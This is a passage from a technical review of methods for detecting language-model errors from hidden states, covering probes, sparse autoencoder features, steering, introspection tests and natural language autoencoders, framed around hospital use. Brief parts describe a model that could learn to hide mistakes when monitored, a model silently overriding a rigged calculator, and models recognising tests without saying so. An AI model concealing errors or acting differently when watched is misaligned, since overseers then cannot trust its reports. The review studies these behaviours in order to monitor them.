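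The probes distinguished high entropy from low with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.95. They predicted errors about as well as probes trained on correctness when the test questions resembled the training questions, and 2 to 11 points better on unfamiliar tasks. Sampling ten answers worked better than either kind of probe.

Kossen and colleagues also tested whether the probe followed the model's uncertainty. They gave Llama 2 7B passages that contained the answers, which raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores dropped as well, even though it was trained without such passages. This is good evidence that the probe tracks semantic entropy, but it also means the probe shares semantic entropy's main weakness. A wrong answer that the model repeats in all ten samples is labeled "low", so the probe is trained to give such errors low scores.

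### Flagging invented details as the model writes

These probes give one score per answer, but a discharge summary or legal memo may contain dozens of facts, most of them right. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes it, so software can highlight the doubtful parts or stop the answer midway.

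Obeso and colleagues focused on entities, such as names, dates, places and citations, because an entity begins and ends at definite tokens. They asked models for long, detailed answers on subjects including science, famous people and court cases. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and labeled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated, so some real but obscure details are probably mislabeled.

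The labels contain other errors. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the team planted 904 errors in text based on Wikipedia, the labelling system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

The linear version applies the usual formula to the hidden state of each token $i$, at a layer 95% of the way through the model:

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

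An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, and an error may be in only one of them. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final "02" may be wrong, and penalising a low score on "born" would train the probe to flag a correct token. The team therefore started by training on every token and gradually shifted the weight to each entity's highest-scoring token. The probe then has to give a high score to at least one token of an invented entity and low scores to all the tokens of a real one.

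The second version uses LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers. These change the hidden states so that errors become easier to detect, but they can also change what the model writes. To limit this, the team added a penalty for shifting the model's token probabilities from their original values. With a suitable penalty, the LoRA probe on Llama 3.1 8B kept an AUROC of 0.89, and the model retained its general knowledge and writing quality.

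The table gives results for the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The percentages in brackets are the share of hallucinated items the detector catches at a threshold where it wrongly flags 10% of the good ones.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact: long factual answers | 0.71 (39%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.90 (72%) |
| HealthBench: long medical answers | 0.60 (26%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.91 (71%) |
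| TriviaQA: short answers | 0.81 (55%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.98 (95%) |
| MATH: worked solutions | 0.79 (40%) | 0.86 (69%) | 0.88 (65%) |

The medical result is the most relevant to a hospital, particularly since the training data contained no HealthBench questions. The probes also did well on maths, although they had not trained on it and it has no entities to check. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, however, the linear probe did slightly worse than token entropy on TriviaQA and than semantic entropy on MATH.

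The comparison on long answers is somewhat biased towards the probes. The same labelling system produced the training and test labels, so a probe could score higher by learning patterns specific to that system, including its mistakes. Semantic entropy is not trained, so it lacks this advantage. Still, the bias seems unlikely to explain a gap of 0.27 on medical answers.

In a medical answer with 100 entities, 20 of them invented, the LoRA probe at the threshold in the table would catch about 14 of the invented entities, miss 6, and wrongly flag 8 of the 80 real ones. That could help a clinician decide what to check first, but it isn't accurate enough to justify approving the unflagged entities without reading them. Obeso and colleagues also consider the performance insufficient for high-stakes use.

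The researchers also tested abstention on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models find hard. The software stopped the answer and replaced it with "I don't know" as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. Without monitoring, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

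Entity labels also miss some errors. For example, a sentence can wrongly claim that a real drug treats a real disease without containing any invented names. In some cases the labeller marked a whole phrase as wrong, but the method was not designed for such errors.

Another result complicates the idea that these probes detect the writing model's own uncertainty. A probe trained on one model's hidden states usually worked almost as well on another model's text as on its own model's text, with AUROCs within 0.02 to 0.04 of each other. The reading model's hidden states can't contain the writing model's uncertainty, so much of the signal must come from the text and from information about the subject stored in the reading model. Measuring how much a probe adds to what a good reader could tell from the text requires separate experiments.

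Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, report that a small neural network probe scored 0.95 on LongFact answers, compared with 0.90 for a linear probe. Their results table gives identical figures for AUROC and accuracy, which are different measures, so at least one column is probably wrong and the improvement needs retesting.

### ACUTE and the cost of a wrong decision

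A hospital must decide whether to release each of the model's answers, and releasing a wrong dose is worse than withholding a right one. In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained probes for this decision and proposed a way to score them.

Their score, EURO, depends on a risk level $u$ between 0 and 1, which is also the confidence an answer needs before the software releases it. Write $R$ for the number of right answers released and $W$ for the number of wrong answers withheld. Then

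$$\text{EURO}(u) = \frac{(1-u)\,R + u\,W}{(1-u)\,R_{\text{all}} + u\,W_{\text{all}}}$$

where $R_{\text{all}}$ and $W_{\text{all}}$ count all the right and all the wrong answers. A perfect detector scores 1. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are right and $u$ is 0.9. Releasing everything scores 0.1, and withholding everything scores 0.9. So a high EURO at a high risk level may only mean that the detector withholds nearly everything, and the useful comparison is with simpler methods on the same task.

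ACUTE averages the hidden states over an answer's tokens and feeds the result, along with the answer's probability, to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Other versions first compress the hidden states from all layers. The team tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions, tool calls (structured commands to other software) and short summaries of scientific papers. The table shows the average EURO over all risk levels, with the average over the top third in brackets.

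| Task | Answer's own probability | Probability after recalibration | Best ACUTE version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.72 (0.54) | 0.79 (0.74) | 0.83 (0.80) |
| Tool calls (APIGen) | 0.53 (0.80) | 0.78 (0.82) | 0.88 (0.88) |
| Summaries (SCITLDR) | 0.66 (0.92) | 0.77 (0.92) | 0.78 (0.92) |

On multiple-choice questions, simple recalibration gave most of the benefit, and hidden states added a smaller amount. Hidden states helped most with tool calls and made almost no difference on summaries, perhaps because a summary counted as right if its wording overlapped enough with a reference summary, which is a crude test of correctness.

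ACUTE also needed few labels. With Gemma 3 12B on tool calls, most versions did better with 25 training examples than the recalibration methods did with 1,000. If that held for dosing, a pharmacist could label enough answers in an afternoon, although a few dozen examples would be too few to test the probe properly. Running the probe adds almost no time. In one measurement with a larger model, writing the answer took 15.75 seconds and scoring it took 0.00007 seconds.

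### How an answer takes shape across layers

Most probes look at hidden states as they stand at one point in the model. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) instead measures how the hidden state changes on its way through the layers. In each layer, a component called the MLP adds a list of numbers $m_\ell$ to the hidden state. Adding these up layer by layer traces a path, and eleven features describe its shape. One of them, coherence, compares the distance from start to finish with the length of the route:

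$$c_\ell = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_{k \le \ell} m_k \right\rVert}{\sum_{k \le \ell} \lVert m_k \rVert}$$

It is 1 when every layer pushes in the same direction and near 0 when the layers cancel out. A logistic regression combines the features with the probability of the model's chosen option.

The test covered nine models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, on five sets of four-option questions. It measured the error rate among the answers kept, averaged over cutoffs from keeping only the most confident answers to keeping them all. The new score beat the option's probability alone in 41 of 45 cases, and in the other four it was worse by no more than 0.2 points. For Qwen2.5 72B, the average error rate fell from 7.3% to 5.3% on general knowledge and from 25.6% to 8.8% on a summarisation task. In more than half the cases, the new score also matched or beat a larger probe trained on the full hidden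 states of every layer.

The method may help detect some confident errors. In one pair of answers from Qwen2.5 14B, one right and one wrong, the model gave each chosen option a probability of about 0.97. The hidden states took different paths through the layers, and the one behind the wrong answer pointed in its final direction from the early layers on. This pair is only an illustration, and the warning signs varied by task. Late, abrupt changes predicted errors on the summarisation task, while the signs were weaker and more spread out on a reading test. The method must be fitted again for every model and task, and so far it works only for multiple choice.

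### Scoring a question before the answer exists

A probe can also use the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. Kossen and colleagues found that such a probe predicted semantic entropy only slightly less well than one applied to the finished answer. Like semantic entropy itself, the resulting score applies to the question rather than to any particular answer.

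Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, tried to strengthen such probes. They inserted a few artificial tokens into the model's input, usually at the beginning, and trained the numbers that represent them together with the probe. The model's own parameters stayed fixed. These are the AUROCs when the probes read the finished answer, with the plain linear probe first and PEP second:

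| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K (school maths) | MedQA (medical exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.51 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 → 0.86 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.76 → 0.87 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.74 → 0.84 |

PEP, applied before the answer was generated, beat the linear probe applied to the finished answer in eight of the nine combinations. PEP has many more trained parameters than the linear probe, so this result doesn't mean the answer contains no useful information.

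Detection on medical questions depended heavily on the size of the model. On the smallest model, neither probe did better than guessing. PEP also takes much longer to train than a linear probe, up to about 27 hours on one high-end processor. It performed poorly on unfamiliar material. When it was trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third, its AUROCs were between 0.52 and 0.63.

### Asking a question and reading the hidden state

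In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) asked a model to judge an answer, much as P(True) does, but fitted a probe to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would reply. They call this prompted probing. Both work at OpenAI, so they could run this method on a version of GPT-4o, a closed model.

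For their test of hallucinations, they sampled five answers to each SimpleQA question and kept only the questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. This gave them 10,000 answers, half of them right, to about 6,000 questions. No question appeared in both the training and test sets. Leaving out the questions with mixed results probably made the task easier than it would be in deployment.

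With enough training data, every kind of probe tested detected wrong answers much better than the model's own "Yes" or "No" did. Prompted probing worked best when labels were scarce. Adding the model's reply as an extra input to the probe did not improve detection further, so on these tasks the hidden state seems to have already contained any useful information in the reply.

The method requires an extra pass through the model for each check. If the question comes after the text, the model can process the text once and then answer several questions about it, so multiple checks take less computation. Tillman and Mossing admit that their comparison was probably unfair to plain questioning, because they put little effort into wording the questions and didn't let the model reason before replying. Letting it reason first might close part of the gap.

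They also raise a more unusual risk. If training ever rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, the monitoring question itself could trigger the hiding. A probe that adds no text to the conversation can't trigger it this way. They saw no sign of the problem in their hallucination results.

### Probes on visible reasoning

When a model reasons at length before answering, the probability it assigns to its final answer mostly shows that it has settled on one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for a better signal of whether an answer is right in the reasoning, where the model often reaches an answer, expresses doubt about it and starts again.

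In one experiment, researchers split a model's reasoning into segments at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". A second model found the intermediate answer in each segment and marked it right or wrong. The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict these labels from the last layer's hidden state at the end of each segment. In many cases, the best network was a linear probe.

Across six open-weight reasoning models and four sets of maths and logic problems, the probes generally had AUROCs above 0.7, and the best, on hard competition problems, exceeded 0.9. They were also well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 10 points or less in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and problem set, and at most 14 in the rest. But these probes were tested on the same kind of problem they were trained on, and probes trained on maths did worse on logic.

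The classifiers could also predict, to some extent, whether an answer would be correct before it appeared. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the classifier's accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of a stretch of reasoning and was already about 65% a tenth of the way in. An operator could use the classifier's score to stop the reasoning as soon as an intermediate answer looks reliable. Zhang and colleagues cut the number of tokens by up to 24% this way without making the model's answers less accurate.

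The experiments used problems whose answers software can check. Software can rarely check clinical reasoning, so clinicians would have to label the intermediate conclusions. A probe trained on algebra also may not work on diagnoses.

### Choosing the layer and the token

The studies read different parts of the model, so an operator can't simply copy one setting:

| Study | Token it reads | Depth in the model |
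|---|---|---|
| Kossen and colleagues | End of the question or end of the answer | Best in later layers for short answers, often in middle ones for long answers |
| Obeso and colleagues | Every token | Fixed at 95% |
| Subramani and colleagues | Average over the answer | Improves from about 40% to 65%, then levels off |
| Tillman and Mossing | End of the text or of the added question | Best at about 75% |
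| Mrykhin and Malykh | End of the question or end of the answer | Best at 68–89%, depending on the model |
| Zhang and colleagues | End of each stretch of reasoning | Fixed at the last layer |

Kossen and colleagues attribute the middle layers' better results on long answers to what the other layers encode. In their account, early layers mostly represent the words themselves, which are weak evidence of whether an answer is right. The last layers prepare the next token, which in a long answer often has nothing to do with the fact in doubt.

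A common approach is to fit a probe at every layer and keep the best. Choosing that layer on the test data makes the reported AUROC a little too high, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Mrykhin and Malykh chose the linear probe's layer on a separate validation set, which avoids this bias. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) finds that combining layers by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data, removes the performance loss from picking a layer by rule of thumb. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) offers a way to choose a layer without labels.

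Results also depend on which tokens the classifier reads. Tillman and Mossing found that averaging over a whole passage worked much worse than reading its last token, yet averaging worked well for Subramani and colleagues, possibly because ACUTE averages only over the answer. A right and a wrong answer to the same question share all the question's tokens, so including them dilutes the signal. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* reports consistent gains from reading the end of the answer's first sentence rather than the end of the whole answer. In an answer about dosing, the dose is often at the end of the first sentence.

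## Experiments that trace which internal features carry doubt

A probe can predict errors from a part of the hidden state that has no effect on the answer. To learn which parts affect the answer, researchers change them while the model runs and observe the output. If strengthening one component makes a model refuse questions it normally answers, that component can influence the decision to refuse.

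### Splitting a hidden state into features

A single number in a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning, because models spread each concept over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ as a sum of a few directions, which researchers call features. It computes a long list of feature strengths $\mathbf{a}$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the hidden state from them:

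$$\mathbf{a} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert_0$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the number of features in use, which favours short descriptions. Researchers work out what each feature means by reading the text on which it is active, rather than choosing its meaning in advance.

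Once they have a feature, they can add its direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ to the hidden state with some strength $\alpha$:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

This is called steering, and it turns a guess about a feature's meaning into an experiment.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that separate things a model knows from things it doesn't. They asked two small Gemma 2 models from Google about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they left out the rest.

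One feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. The "unknown" feature responded to an invented player, Wilson Brown, the film title *20 Angry Men* and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers.

The researchers tested steering on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by asking it 100 questions about unknown items, some of which it refused to answer even without steering. Strengthening the "unknown" feature raised refusals to almost 100% in every category. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights cut refusals sharply. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, and in one example the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown instead of declining.

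Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. In later layers, some attention heads (components that copy information between tokens) collect facts from the last token of a name. The "unknown" feature reduces these heads' attention to the name, so they retrieve less.

The steering was strong, with a vector about twice the length of the hidden state. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment shows that these features can control refusals, but it is weaker evidence of how much they matter at their normal strength.

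A model can recognise a name and still give a wrong answer about it. In a separate search, Ferrando and colleagues compared right and wrong answers, leaving out refusals, and found a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model that was more active before wrong answers. In ordinary text, it is active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Used alone to detect errors, it had an AUROC of 0.73, which is modest compared with the best probes, though those were tested on different models and questions. Its advantage is that a person can read examples of what activates it. *Gradient Anatomy's Hallucination Robustness in Medical Q&A* describes a classifier that combines many such features to predict invented answers to medical questions, and reports that steering the model with these features made it invent less.

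### The circuit behind a refusal

Researchers at Anthropic found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced more of its steps. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks something, and features for familiar people and topics suppress it. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppresses the "can't answer" features and the model replies "Basketball". The made-up name Michael Batkin doesn't suppress them, so the model apologises and declines to answer.

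To test this, the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, which made the model name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening the same features in the Jordan question sometimes made the model produce words that suggest uncertainty. But strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it refuse the Jordan question. The interventions that worked were also much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the explanation.

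These experiments suggest how a model comes to give some made-up answers confidently. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer. The same error could arise in medicine when a user asks about a rare interaction of a very common drug. The drug's familiar name would switch off the default refusal, even if the model had learned nothing about the interaction.

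*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* gives another example of a model that recognizes something but is wrong about it. When asked in Arabic, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering its recognition features still works on that false belief. A monitor built on these features could catch questions about obscure things but would tend to miss errors about familiar ones.

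### Neurons that adjust the spread of probabilities

Models also contain components that change how confident a prediction is without changing the prediction. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines two kinds of neuron in the last layer. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state, scaled by how active the neuron is.

Entropy neurons work through a normalisation step just before the logits. In simplified form,

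$$\mathbf{z} = W_U\,\frac{\mathbf{h} - \bar{h}}{s(\mathbf{h})}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the mean of the numbers in the hidden state, $s(\mathbf{h})$ is their standard deviation and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the result into logits. An entropy neuron adds numbers in a direction that $W_U$ almost ignores. That leaves the numerator's effect on the logits nearly unchanged but makes $s(\mathbf{h})$ larger, so all the logits shrink by the same factor.

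If an entropy neuron doubled $s(\mathbf{h})$ in the paracetamol example, the logits would halve and the four probabilities would change from 0.82, 0.13, 0.03 and 0.02 to 0.57, 0.23, 0.11 and 0.09. Entropy would rise from 0.61 to 1.11, and "4" would still be the most likely token.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activity and measured how the model's loss changed, first normally and then with $s(\mathbf{h})$ held constant. Holding $s(\mathbf{h})$ constant made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons. They found entropy neurons in models from five families, with up to 7 billion parameters.

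Token frequency neurons shift a model's predicted probabilities towards or away from each token's overall frequency in text. Models rely on these frequencies when they are very uncertain. Neurons that lower confidence made predictions worse when the model was right and better when it was wrong, as expected from hedging.

A monitor would probably gain little from reading these neurons, because the token probabilities already include their effect. The neurons may matter more for understanding calibration. If a model sets its overall confidence partly separately from its ranking of the options, later training could distort the confidence while leaving the ranking mostly intact. That would fit Kadavath and colleagues' finding that dividing a tuned model's logits by a constant largely restored its calibration, but Stolfo and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

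### Whether models can report their own states

If a model could reliably describe its own internal state, an operator could find out whether it was unsure by asking it. A correct description isn't enough to show that a model has this ability, because models can learn from their training text how people talk about doubt. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore also requires that the report depend on the state it describes, and that the model not infer the state from its own earlier output.

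Lindsey, at Anthropic, tested whether a model could report a concept planted in its hidden states. To get a direction for "all caps", he recorded the model's hidden states on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those on a control prompt. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts, added the direction to its hidden states and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought about loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

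Even with the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept only about 20% of the time. The other models that could do this succeeded less often.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to error detection. He made the model's reply begin with an out-of-place word, "bread", and asked about it in the next turn. The model described the word as an accident. When he also injected the "bread" direction into the hidden states before the word, the model described it as intended. So the model was comparing its output with its earlier internal state, and one might want it to do the same with a mistaken dose.

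Later work supports the detection result but limits what it means. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection test on large open-weight models. The models could detect an abnormality even when they could not reliably identify it, and they tended to guess common, concrete concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) found moderate detection rates with no false alarms across varied prompts. The ability came from later training, not pretraining, and the models did not show all of it by default. Removing the directions involved in refusals improved detection by about 50%, and adding a trained steering direction improved it by about 75%.

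None of these injections tests whether a model can report doubt that comes from missing knowledge. An injected concept is an artificial disturbance, and missing knowledge about a drug may not register as one. At a 20% detection rate, a model's report that it notices nothing unusual is also very weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Natural language autoencoders

Another approach trains a second model to describe the first one's hidden states. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one hidden state and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, produces an estimate $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ of the hidden state from those passages alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when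 $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is close to the original.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}$$

which is 0 for always guessing the average hidden state $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. After an initial round of training on text summaries, the pairs scored 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

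The score does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the researchers checked them in other ways. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely reduced the score, which suggests that the descriptions did not rely on hidden codes. In another check, the descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 had planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt the hidden state and steered the model with the difference, which worked about half the time.

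The descriptions also contain many false details. One description, for a text about Korean history, named a historical record that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred over several tokens were also more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for recurring themes and confirm them by other means.

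These descriptions have come close to revealing doubt in two cases. In one, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The description at that token referred to deception and to something being incorrect, while the descriptions just before it did not. A hospital would want to know if an assistant had silently overruled a drug database, but in this case an alarm based on the description would have flagged a correct answer.

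In the second case, which the team calls "answer thrashing", the model kept writing 48 although its own working consistently gave 24. The researchers suspected that the model had memorised a wrong answer and used the descriptions to investigate. They picked both cases because the behaviour already looked odd, so the cases can't show how often a description would reveal a wrong answer that looked normal.

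The same team did systematically test for another unspoken state, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens per transcript and counted any that mentioned a test. On ordinary coding sessions, 4% of transcripts were positive. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its text. Making the test prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate. These percentages are not calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. An equivalent study of doubt would check whether descriptions mention uncertainty more often for wrong answers than for right ones.

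### The Jacobian lens

In 2026, Anthropic researchers also introduced a simpler way to translate a hidden state, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of words that a hidden state tends to make the model write, either now or later. It relies on a matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell)\right)$$

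The derivative measures how a small change to the hidden state at token $t$ affects the last layer's hidden state at $t$ or a later token $t'$. The researchers average it over tokens and 1,000 prompts, which removes effects specific to one context. They then apply the model's usual normalisation and conversion to probabilities.

Researchers checked the lens by editing what it reads. When they asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar unstated step, such swaps redirected 54–70% of answers.

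Some of the lens readings resemble doubt. In one experiment, they indicated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had detected a bug in code it was reading. In another, the word "BUT" appeared in the readings when the researchers started a model's reply in a way that conflicted with its preferences. These examples don't establish that words like "wrong" or "unsure" appear more often before factual errors.

The lens covers only concepts that fit in one token, and the concepts it detects at any moment account for less than 10% of the variation in the hidden states. Well-practised behaviour may not involve these concepts at all, so a monitor that relies on the lens could miss a wrong dose that the model recalls automatically.

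Replications of the J-Lens have had mixed results. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared it with the logit lens, an older method that applies the final conversion directly to earlier layers. The logit lens performed better at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. A replication on the far larger Qwen 3.6 27B supported the central claims, so the J-Lens may work only in more capable models.

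### Predicting errors from a known mechanism

Features that help produce an answer might better predict errors on unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, using Llama 3 8B on tasks whose internal mechanism earlier research had at least partly identified.

One task asks whether an item's price falls within a given range. To answer correctly, the model must work out whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one. The researchers first find the part of the hidden state that holds such an intermediate result. To score the answer to a new question, they copy that part into the model's runs on $k$ other questions that it is known to have answered correctly. They then count how often the outcome matches what the copied result should produce:

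$$f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{outcome}_i = \text{expected outcome}_i\right]$$

They call this counterfactual simulation. A high score means the model is still using its usual method and that irrelevant details of the prompt aren't affecting its answer.

The researchers then changed the prompts in ways that should not alter the correct method. For half of these tests, the table gives the AUROCs of the best token-probability score on each test and of a probe on the last token of the prompt.

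| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Token probability | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range: lira sign replaces dollar sign | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Working out whom a sentence refers to: names in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Factual recall: different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU: distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
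| Following an instruction to withhold *Harry Potter* knowledge: reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten tests. In the price-range test, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 on familiar prompts to 0.63 when only the currency symbol changed. Training the probe on the causally important part of the hidden state raised the second figure only to 0.69. So in that test, most of counterfactual simulation's advantage came from intervening rather than from choosing a better part of the hidden state to read.

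The advantage was smallest where researchers understood the mechanism least. On unmodified MMLU questions, which span many subjects and have no single method of solution, counterfactual simulation scored 0.79 and plain token probability scored 0.81. In medicine, counterfactual simulation might suit calculating a dose from body weight, because the steps are fixed and researchers can specify the correct intermediate results. It might be less suited to choosing a drug for a patient with several illnesses, because there is no agreed procedure for doing so.

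### Live monitoring and later investigation

The methods differ enormously in how much computation they need:

| Method | Extra computation | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| One sparse autoencoder feature | One weighted sum per token | Live |
| Jacobian lens, limited to a few words | About one weighted sum per word, at each token and layer | Possibly live, once tested on errors |
| Counterfactual simulation | $k$ extra runs per answer | Live for narrow tasks, or spot checks |
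| Asking the model about its state | One extra reply | Neither yet |
| Natural language autoencoder | About 500 written tokens per hidden state | Investigation |
| Steering experiments | Repeated runs with different changes | Investigation |

A single feature takes as much compute to run as a linear probe. A probe trained on labelled answers is probably better for catching errors live, because it can combine everything in the hidden state that predicts them. An interpretable feature is more useful alongside the probe, where it can help a reviewer see whether an alarm came from an unfamiliar drug name or from something else.

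A natural language autoencoder would take about 150,000 tokens to describe every token of a 300-token answer, but only about 1,000 to describe the two tokens of "4 grams". An operator who can recompute the hidden states could easily do the latter after a serious incident. Training the autoencoder is the larger obstacle. For the open-weight Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Investigators can skip this training for some open-weight models, because Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* announces public code and an interactive demonstration, and Hugging Face's *Jacobian Lens* page offers ready-made lenses.

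For example, an investigator could use these tools to hypothesise that the model recognised the drug but had no information about the interaction, and then test this by steering the model. If suppressing the recognition features turned the wrong answer into a refusal, as it did in the Karpathy example, that would support the explanation. Without such a test, a plausible explanation would not establish why a patient received the wrong dose.

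## Comparisons of internal signals with the text alone

An organisation that runs an open-weight model already has the model's answers and token probabilities, and it can sample more answers. Saving hidden states and training a probe takes extra work, and the value of that work depends on how many errors the probe catches that a detector using only the answers and token probabilities would miss.

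### What a fair comparison needs

A probe's AUROC doesn't settle this, because the probe may catch only errors that the text already gives away. A probe that mainly detects questions about children's doses, for example, does no more than a search for the word "child". The relevant quantity is the gain from adding the hidden states $H$ to everything else the operator has, $S$:

$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S + H) - \text{AUROC}(S)$$

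*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) centers on this difference. The difference means little unless both detectors use the same training questions, test questions and learning procedure. $S$ also has to be as strong as the operator could make it, since almost anything improves a weak baseline.

The gain from using hidden states over the text alone has no fixed value, because hidden states can add less when the text-only baseline reads the text better. A model computes its hidden states from the text it has read, so an operator can recompute them later from a complete log. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) states formally that a probe on the hidden states can't beat the best possible detector that reads the text. Hidden states are useful because the model has already done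 much computation on the text that a simple detector couldn't repeat.

### The added value in two cybersecurity tasks

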